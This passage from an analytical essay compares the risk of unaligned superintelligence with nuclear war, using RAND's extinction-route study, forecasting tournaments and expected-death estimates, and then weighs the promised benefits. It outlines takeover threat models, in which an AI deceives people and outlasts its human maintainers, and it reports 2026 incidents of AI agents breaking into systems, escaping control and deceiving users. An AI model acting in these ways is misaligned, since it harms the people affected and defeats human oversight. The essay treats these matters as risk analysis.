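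The third route gave the most worrying result. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but deliberate interference with the atmosphere could in principle leave none. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the team's hypothesis, although the researchers were unsure how AI would help cause it.

In all three cases, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
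- control over the physical systems involved
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, "perhaps even unintentionally". According to the passages in The Sociable, an attacker could also combine several methods, so that no single one would have to reach everybody, and the next natural disaster might kill off a small surviving population.

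RAND also found that extinction by these routes could not happen by accident. This doesn't contradict MIRI's view that extinction could be a side effect, because MIRI has in mind the industrial expansion of a system that people can no longer stop, which is not one of RAND's three routes.

The Existential Risk Observatory raises a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to these three fields, and argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about one in 8,000. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. A commenter objected that this changes the question, because RAND had chosen to study techniques that could kill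 everyone, and that the Observatory should have offered a concrete strategy of its own. RAND identified real obstacles for an AI at war with the rest of the world, but they would be much smaller for an AI that already governed it.

AI's need for human maintainers may be the best protection for now. According to The Sociable, RAND found that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until machines could replace them. The automation that Kulveit and colleagues describe would gradually remove that reason.

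### The case that damage would stay bounded

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for limited damage in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of an autonomous superintelligent entity. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own pace. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, language models are an example of an invention and AI code editors are an example of a product. In safety-critical fields, adoption lags decades behind technical ability because institutions and regulators move slowly. High test scores are therefore weak evidence of how soon AI will change such fields.

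If they are right, slow adoption would limit the damage from AI. Hospitals, grid operators and armies would not hand over control until a system had worked for years in less important jobs. Many of its faults would show up there, while they were still easy to fix, so most failures would be contained accidents.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by the blogger oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But it calls their reasoning a non sequitur, because AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if the technology is unlike any before it. Competition could also speed up adoption, since an army that waits decades to adopt AI may face one that already has it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI systems as already entering biological research, cyber operations and military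 decision-making. This shows that cautious fields have started to adopt AI, but not that they have given it control.

More importantly, slow adoption limits only the power people choose to give AI. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about power that an AI takes by deception or hacking, which a regulator cannot prevent by withholding approval. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this problem by denying that AI will be that kind of agent. That is a reason to think the dangerous system will never exist, so it belongs in the estimate of probability. They argue well against mass death from ordinary AI failures, but they don't establish a firm limit on what an unaligned superintelligence could do.

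### Compared with nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear war | Unaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on deaths | 5.3–5.7 billion in Xia's worst case | Everyone, about 8 billion |
| Survivors | At least a billion | Possibly none |
| Recovery | Slow and uncertain, but the cold fades | Impossible while the system opposes it |
| Does the threat act by itself? | No, people have to use the weapons | Yes |
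| Deterrence | Governments fear retaliation | May work on governments, but probably not on the system |
| Do danger and benefit come from the same object? | Mostly not | Yes |

The worst case for an unaligned superintelligence is at least as bad as the worst case for nuclear war, because an AI might start a nuclear war. It could be worse because the system might then attack the survivors. After a nuclear war alone, people would face hunger and cold, but nothing would be hunting them or undoing their repairs. An unaligned superintelligence could also harm countries that had no part in creating it, just as a nuclear winter could harm countries that had no part in the war.

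Unlike a warhead, an unaligned superintelligence would have plans of its own. MIRI notes that whoever builds a conventional technology normally "has" it and can use it to gain an advantage, whereas an unaligned superintelligence would be an adversary to its builder too. If governments believed this, they would have a stronger reason to avoid building superintelligence than they had to avoid building nuclear weapons, because the winner of the race would die with everyone else. A government that did not believe it would see superintelligence as an enormous prize.

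Nuclear deterrence works because each government wants to keep its cities, and its rivals could destroy them even after being attacked. A superintelligence might not value any city, and it could keep copies of itself in many countries. People could threaten to shut it down, but only if they recognised the danger before they lost the ability to do it. Governments could still try to deter one another from building such a system, for example by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

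The last difference makes superintelligence harder to give up than nuclear weapons. A country can scrap its nuclear weapons and still run nuclear power stations, although the two share some materials and expertise. A superintelligence might cure diseases through its skill at planning and overcoming obstacles, but the same skill would make an unaligned system so dangerous. MIRI observes that people could make one safe by burying it deep underground with no network connection, but then it would be useless. Giving up superintelligence would therefore also mean giving up whatever it could have done for medicine.

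## Estimating how likely each catastrophe is

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) found that 110 nuclear specialists gave a median probability of 5% that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. A year earlier, AI researchers gave the same median for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey of the field. Although the medians match, they provide almost no evidence about which danger is greater.

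Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800, while the AI question covered only extinction or something equally final. The nuclear forecast ended in 2045, but the AI question, in its basic form, had no deadline. The respondents also came from different fields, and some groups give high numbers more readily than others. On the same nuclear question, 41 superforecasters gave a median of 1%, and members of the US public gave 10%.

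A fair comparison therefore uses the same threshold, the same period and the same forecasters. Otherwise, even estimates of a single danger can contradict each other. In 2022, one group of superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The superforecasters in the 2024 study gave only a 1% chance of at least 10 million deaths by 2045. The second estimate should be higher, because any war that killed 800 million people would also kill 10 million, and five fewer years can hardly explain why it is lower. The most likely explanation is that the two groups contained different people.

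Estimates covering different periods are easier to compare if the yearly risk is constant. A yearly risk of r adds up to 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ over n years, so an 8% chance over 78 years corresponds to about 0.11% a year. Williams and colleagues convert older surveys in this way. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. That is twenty times the 0.11% implied by nuclear experts in 2022, but the 2022 question was about a tenth of humanity dying, while a single bomb on one city would have counted as an attack in the 2005 survey. The conversion makes little sense for superintelligence because nobody has built one yet, so the danger in 2027 could be very different from the danger in 2060.

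### One tournament, both dangers

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the 10% threshold, comes closest to following the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about both dangers, with the same thresholds and deadlines. Participants worked in teams, shared their reasons and tried to persuade one another before giving their final answers. Since nobody could check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for accurately predicting one another's answers and for writing well-argued explanations.

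| Median forecast for 2100 | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.55% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome, by a factor of 1.5 for catastrophe and more than five for extinction.

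The medians also imply that superforecasters expected about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes and one in six AI catastrophes to cause human extinction. For experts, the figures were about one in 15 and one in four. Both groups thus expected some people to survive a nuclear war, but were much less confident that anyone would survive an AI catastrophe.

Only the superforecasters' rows can be compared directly, because the same group estimated both risks. Among the experts, 13 nuclear specialists estimated the nuclear risk and AI specialists estimated the AI risk, and people who choose to work on a danger probably rate it higher than others do. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had also attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat.

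The participants disagreed about which past events to count when estimating the risk of nuclear war. No nuclear weapon has killed a tenth of humanity, so the most common starting point was a rate of zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some used the statistical rule of three, which states that if something has not happened in n years, we can be 95% confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n. For 77 years, that limit is 3.9%, so the peaceful record alone does not rule out a yearly chance high enough to make a catastrophe nearly certain by 2100. Forecasters who put more weight on near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, tended to give higher estimates, and those who doubted nuclear winter gave lower ones.

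On AI, they disagreed about whether anyone would build a sufficiently advanced system in time, whether it could overcome the practical difficulty of killing so many people, and whether people would hand it control of important systems. The superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the organisers told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, they put the chance of extinction at 1%. The second question did not specify a cause, so the comparison is rough, but they seem to have been calm about AI largely because they expected it to arrive late.

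### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. One of those results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

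Across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, the worried experts were about as accurate as the other group. Individuals in neither group beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. People's short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk in 2100.

The check does support a smaller correction. AI advanced faster than superforecasters expected, and their estimates of extinction rose when they assumed faster progress. By their own reasoning, their 2022 figures for AI are probably too low. The institute reported no comparable surprise about nuclear weapons, so correcting the AI figures could erase nuclear war's lead at the catastrophe threshold, 4% against 2.13%.

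### The 2026 panel and its two scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, executives, economists and policy researchers. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe directly, using the same 10% threshold. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks by 2030.

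| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves roughly 5% for nuclear war, pandemics and all other non-AI causes. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, which again leaves about 5% for the other causes. Subtracting one median from another is only approximate, but by these estimates AI is about twice as dangerous as all other causes combined if progress is rapid, and less than half as dangerous if it is slow.

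The panel's AI figures cover people using AI to kill as well as unaligned superintelligence. Some forecasters thought AI was becoming involved in almost every route to catastrophe, so AI's share may include some nuclear wars.

For work done on computers, the slow scenario already looked out of date by December 2026. In April and May, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison in which the Mythos preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time,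 up from 50% for models released in 2025. It also says that Anthropic's researchers believed AI had made them about four times as productive, though this is likely an overestimate.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says that by November it was very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers felt sure AI would not do soon.

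However, none of this evidence concerns physical work, which the rapid scenario also requires. The panel's timelines were also slower. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job at a reasonable cost, and expected this around 2050 if it happened. Those experts may well be repeating the mistake of 2022, and intellectual work matters more than robotics for the arrival of superintelligence, so events so far resemble the rapid scenario more than the slow one. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 60% chance and the slow one 40% would put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. The AI risk exceeds the 5% for all other causes if the rapid scenario's probability is above 37.5%.

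### Higher numbers, and who gives them

People who work on AI risk often give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a private conference, the Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and including disempowerment makes a large difference. One respondent, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

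Selection probably explains much of the rest. Few people devote a career to a danger they consider negligible, and a critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas. The effect can be very strong. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience that came to hear about the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers.

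The researchers' figure is harder to attribute to selection bias. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, without mentioning risk in the invitation. Of these, 2,778 (about 15%) took part, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5% median as the whole group, so the median was not the product of people already worried about AI. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. An expected-value calculation that treats every respondent as equally credible would use the mean, but a few extreme answers would then strongly affect the result.

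Newer surveys of researchers have used different questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this because of job losses or cybercrime while thinking extinction very unlikely. According to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London had earlier surveyed over 4,000 researchers and concluded that most were not concerned about an existential threat. AI Impacts gives a response rate of only 4% for what appears to be the same survey.

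Some of the most alarming estimates come from inside AI companies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of alignment methods at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Researchers at these companies know the technology better than almost anyone, so they are good judges of how soon it will become dangerous. But extinction also depends on weapons, disease and how governments respond, which a superforecaster with a background in geopolitics may understand better. Those who speak out are also self-selected, so their estimates may not represent their colleagues' views.

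### What the behaviour of present models adds

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts how AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems over several months in 2026. Common Dreams also mentions reports of agents that escaped human control and deceived users.

Such incidents should raise an estimate only to the extent that they are more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. Suppose someone starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks the incidents are twice as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. The odds become 2 to 19, and the probability rises to about 9.5%. If the incidents are equally likely in both worlds, the estimate should stay at 5%.

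A ratio far above two is hard to defend, because new software usually fails in embarrassing ways before people learn to control it, and breaking into a computer system is far easier than overpowering humanity. But the incidents do show that training does not yet reliably keep agents within the limits their makers intended. Hubinger, who is alarmed about future systems, told the public that "the risk from present models is low". So the incidents are mainly evidence about whether a superintelligence would be unaligned, and much weaker evidence about whether it could kill everyone.

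The record of alignment training is mixed. In memos for the February summit, some participants argued that developers had removed much of the worrying behaviour from models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Others thought that current models were still misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if they were more capable. Partial success is evidence against the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, since methods that correct some faults today might correct more later. However, as they point out, a weak system may behave well only until it is stronger, so success on present models is weaker evidence than failure. Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

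Failures can reduce the danger if people respond to them. Some members of the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe unlikely because smaller disasters would first lead governments to impose safeguards. Such disasters seem likely, since the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The response so far has been uneven. In June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, but the Trump administration later rejected the industry leaders' calls for a slowdown.

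### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor, who made the case for limited damage, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from a long record of past crashes, and scientists can sometimes derive a probability from a well-tested theory, but there is no such record or theory for extinction by AI. The estimates are therefore personal judgements expressed as numbers, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting events that are unique or extremely rare. In their view, a democratic government that restricts people's freedom needs reasons that the public can examine, and such estimates don't provide those reasons.

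There is good evidence for doubting estimates of extinction risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave different examples, the median was one in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, which is plausible, but the institute's tournament did not test this. Discussion doesn't necessarily bring estimates closer together either. The institute later had 22 people with opposing views look for the sources of their disagreement about AI. The concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

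The objection also applies to nuclear war. Published estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons cause extinction or a similar outcome over roughly a century range from 0.005% to 1.58%, although the definitions of that outcome differ slightly. The world has plenty of experience with nuclear weapons but none with nuclear winter or a war between nuclear-armed great powers.

AI Impacts replies that policymakers cannot avoid guessing. A government that lets a technology develop quickly is betting that the harm will be small, even if nobody writes down a probability. Even unreliable guesses from researchers can correct the false belief that nobody in the field is worried. Williams and colleagues add that describing probabilities in words hides disagreement. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but described this to President Kennedy as "a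 fair chance", which Kennedy reportedly took to mean it would probably succeed. In a later study, readers interpreted "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about precision, since these forecasts can't securely support a policy that makes sense at a 4% risk but not at 2%. The ratio between two risk estimates is somewhat more reliable than either estimate alone, provided that the same people made both. In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so comparing the risks cancels out part of each person's general tendency to estimate high or low. Uncertainty also doesn't make a danger small, since the true probability could as easily be higher than the estimate as lower. Whether a very small probability should influence policy at all is a separate dispute.

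### Expected deaths on matched figures

The tournament makes it possible to compare expected deaths by 2100. Extinction would kill eight billion people, while a catastrophe with survivors could kill anything from 800 million to nearly everyone. Suppose that such a catastrophe would kill two billion people on average, whichever danger caused it. With the superforecasters' figures for AI, the calculation is:

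0.38% × 8 billion + (2.13% − 0.38%) × 2 billion = 30 million + 35 million = 65 million

The same calculation for nuclear weapons gives 84 million. The table shows the results with a lower and a higher death toll for catastrophes that leave survivors. The lower toll is the minimum that meets the threshold, and the higher toll is close to Xia's worst case.

| Deaths if some people survive | Nuclear, superforecasters | AI, superforecasters | Nuclear, experts | AI, experts |
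|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 37 million | 44 million | 104 million | 312 million |
| 2 billion | 84 million | 65 million | 193 million | 420 million |
| 5.5 billion | 222 million | 127 million | 454 million | 735 million |

By superforecasters' estimates, AI has the higher expected death toll if the middle figure is below about 1.1 billion, because most of its expected deaths come from extinction. Above that, nuclear war has the higher toll because its catastrophes are more likely. By experts' estimates, AI's toll is 1.6 to 3 times as high across the whole range, but that comparison uses AI specialists' forecasts for AI and nuclear specialists' forecasts for nuclear war.

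Counting smaller nuclear wars would raise the expected deaths from nuclear weapons. For example, a 10% chance of a war that killed 150 million people would add 15 million expected deaths, enough to matter in the superforecasters' columns but not in the experts'. Correcting for the superforecasters' slow AI timelines would raise the expected deaths from AI, and could easily have a larger effect. If superforecasters had put both AI probabilities twice as high, the middle figure for AI would be 131 million, well above the 84 million for nuclear weapons.

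The 2026 panel's figures support a similar conclusion. They cover catastrophe but not extinction, so this comparison assumes that one AI catastrophe in four would kill everyone, as the tournament's AI experts implied, and that any catastrophe short of extinction would kill two billion people. AI would then cause 70 million expected deaths by 2100 if progress is slow and 350 million if it is rapid. Nuclear war would cause 120 million, even if it accounted for the entire 5% left over for other causes and one nuclear catastrophe in 15 ended in extinction. Nuclear war could therefore be the greater danger if AI progress is slow, but if progress is rapid, AI would cause about three times as many expected deaths.

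### The three readings of "nuclear-scale"

Measured by damage, an unaligned superintelligence is easily a risk on the scale of nuclear war. Both groups of forecasters thought an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be several times as likely as a nuclear one to end in human extinction. Even that comparison leaves out outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

The comparison with nuclear war is also reasonable as a claim about expected loss, though with much less confidence. On matched forecasts, expected deaths from AI range from a little over half those from nuclear war to about three times as many, and rapid progress since 2022 is a reason to favour the upper part of that range. But the forecasts cover every way AI could kill people, including deliberate misuse. If only a quarter of the risk came from unaligned superintelligence, it would have a lower expected death toll than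 nuclear war in every row of the table. People who consider such a system nearly impossible will also reject the comparison, and no forecast so far can prove them wrong.

The tournament's organisers collected some direct evidence on the claim about priority by asking participants afterwards how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. They apparently thought that AI had received too little attention for the size of the risk, even if nuclear war deserved more in total.

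The remedies for nuclear war are better understood. The experts in the study by Williams and colleagues thought that six measures, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. They gave the network only a 15% chance of being adopted, or 25% if someone spent $500 million promoting it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI progress deliberately. This makes early work on such tools valuable if it succeeds, but nobody can yet estimate how much another $500 million would reduce the danger. Both dangers belong on the same list of priorities, as the signatories of the 2023 statement asked, but the forecasts don't show which should receive additional funding first.

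## Describing the good outcome

Few people would accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for quicker drug trials, but some might accept it for an end to ageing. Any comparison of "utopia" with a catastrophe therefore has to specify how large the benefits would be.

The promised benefits come in roughly three sizes. The smallest is faster medical progress and economic growth, which would make people healthier and richer much as the past century did. The next is radical life extension and abundance, which would mean that ageing no longer killed people and nobody had to work. The largest is a civilisation so big and long-lasting that everyone alive today would be a tiny fraction of its people.

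### Amodei's promises

The most detailed list comes from the head of Anthropic. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. This is a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that think faster than people. One copy might fall short of superintelligence, but millions working together probably would not. Amodei expects them to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in that time, including:

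- prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and cures for most mental illness
- a human lifespan of about 150 years

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come late, as when biologists who had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Millions of brilliant researchers might therefore make such discoveries ten times as fast. Amodei doubts that they could go 100 times as fast, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

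Some of the promises go beyond what this reasoning supports. According to Amodei, cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, 50 years of progress would cut them by 64% and 100 years by 87%. A 95% cut would take almost 150 years.

The lifespan of 150 has a weaker basis. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, and Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". But the first doubling came largely from preventing childhood deaths, and the next would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges the difference and points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. Even if people gained 50%, American life expectancy would rise from 79 to about 119. Amodei also hopes that people who reached 150 would live to see advances that let them live as long as they wanted. If they stopped ageing and had a constant 0.07% annual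 risk of death, they would live about 1,400 years on average.

For poor countries, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" of 20% economic growth a year. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000, so ten years of such growth would raise it to about $12,400, ignoring population growth. That is close to China's level today. Amodei presents this as a goal rather than the default outcome.

Amodei's public statements have since become bolder. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI might double the human lifespan in five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. In a November 2026 video for investors in Anthropic's share offering, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate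 cancer* (2026) reports. Amodei was more careful in the 2024 essay, counting the years only from the arrival of powerful AI, expecting some rare cancers to persist, and warning that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The video also deserves less weight than the essay because it was a sales pitch.

Doctors and drug makers objected at once. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible, according to Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that cancer is more than one disease, and reported that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly had also pushed back (Marcus, 2026, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*). Other pharmaceutical executives argued that AI cannot bypass trials and approval, as Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

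Amodei's own figures partly support the critics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. At that pace, a cure would need to enter the process by 2028 or 2029 to be ready by late 2036.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial and can be approved faster, as the COVID vaccines were, in nine months. This is a good answer for infections and perhaps for some cancers, where results can appear within months. It is less convincing for preventing Alzheimer's or slowing ageing, because the benefits take years to appear, and trials will have to wait for them unless researchers find early signs that reliably predict them.

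### Life after work and scarcity

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if the promises came true. He assumes that humanity develops superintelligence safely, governs it well and uses it well. Human labour then becomes obsolete, and people enter a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", in which no practical purpose requires their effort. In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) stresses that this goes beyond a society without work or scarcity. A rich person today who has no job still has to exercise to stay fit, but in Bostrom's "solved world" a treatment could replace the exercise. Human nature would also become malleable, as Bostrom puts it, so people could change what they enjoy.

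According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, the book considers many possible sources of meaning, including making the universe more interesting, honouring elders' traditions, and receiving a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something only you can do. Amodei is less worried, because most people are not the best in the world at anything and still enjoy trying. On this view, meaning comes mostly from relationships, not economic work.

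Reviewers quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complain that Bostrom surveys the possible answers without predicting which is right. Arena's reviewer thinks the book pays too little attention to nonhuman minds. People who could redesign themselves would, so a solved world would soon contain few beings with our present bodies and desires. Someone who wants humanity to survive as it is now might count that as a loss.

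Still, these doubts seem to reduce the value of abundance without cancelling it. Children and retired people do little or no paid work, but hardly anyone thinks such lives are pointless.

### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the risks of AI in the spring of 2026 and the benefits between 16 June and 7 July. The table compares the median expert's forecasts for rapid AI progress, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, with what Amodei hopes for within about a decade of powerful AI.

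| | Recent level | Panel, rapid progress | Amodei's hopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 500,000 in 2050 | Few |
| US life expectancy | 79 | 95 in 2100 | About 150 |
| Yearly growth, advanced economies | 2% | 5% in 2050 | 10–20% |
| Yearly growth, developing economies | 4.4% | About 6% in 2050 | 20% |

If progress is slow, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from the three diseases in 2050 and a US life expectancy of 85 in 2100.

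Even in the rapid scenario, the panel expects less than a quarter of the extra years of life that Amodei describes, and expects them much later. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023, so a rise of 16 years over the next 77 would be only slightly faster.

Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would do much about tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in the near term, because they blamed poverty and weak health systems, which better drugs don't fix. Some thought AI might reduce the poverty itself, but some feared that robots would bring factories back to rich countries and close the usual route to development for poor ones. Still, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050, so Amodei's range is within what the panel considers possible.

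Forecasters have underestimated AI before, but that error matters less here because they were asked to assume rapid progress. They might still misjudge how quickly very capable machines would lead to longer lives and higher incomes. Nobody has seen such machines at work, so a careful analyst should run the calculation with both the panel's figures and Amodei's.

The forecast for happiness is the most surprising. When people around the world rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44, and it has barely moved in over a decade. Most groups of forecasters expected about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. They noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the average much, and some feared that AI would deprive people of purpose. The other gains would still matter, since ten more years of life are valuable even if satisfaction stays the same.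 People may also judge their lives against rising expectations, in which case the scale would miss some real improvement. But the forecast is a reason not to assume that a country with ten times the income would be anywhere near ten times as happy.

### From "aligned" to "utopia"

A superintelligence could do exactly what its owner wanted and still leave most people worse off. Suppose it makes an economy five times as large, while wages fall from 60% of output to 10%. If the old economy produced 100, total wages would fall from 60 to 50 even as output rose to 500. Whether workers gained overall would depend on who owned the machines and how much of the profit the government shared out.

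In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei repeats a prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, even as growth reaches 10–20%. He also warns of personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars. John D. Rockefeller's wealth at its height was about 2% of US output, and the richest person today has already passed that share. In the June essay, Amodei describes a world stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting" and suggests taxes on AI companies and long-term income support. Governments might not adopt these policies if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, people lose influence once nobody needs their work.

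Somebody could also use an aligned system to seize power, and a dictatorship that lasted forever could be an existential catastrophe even if it cured cancer. A fully automated drone army might obey orders that human soldiers would refuse. A government could use AI to watch every citizen, and a population without comparable AI would find that government very hard to overthrow. Amodei expects AI to advance health by its nature but sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace.

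The chance of a good outcome is therefore lower than the chance that AI is aligned. If, to use invented figures, the chance is 80% for alignment, 60% for decent government afterwards and 70% for gains that reach most people, the chance of a good outcome is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 34%. Treating every future without an AI takeover as utopia would more than double the expected benefit.

### The case that a near-best future is a narrow target

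In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even a free, rich and peaceful world might miss most of the value that is possible. The essay is part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series on how good the future could be if humanity survives. They define the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of the value of that best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%.

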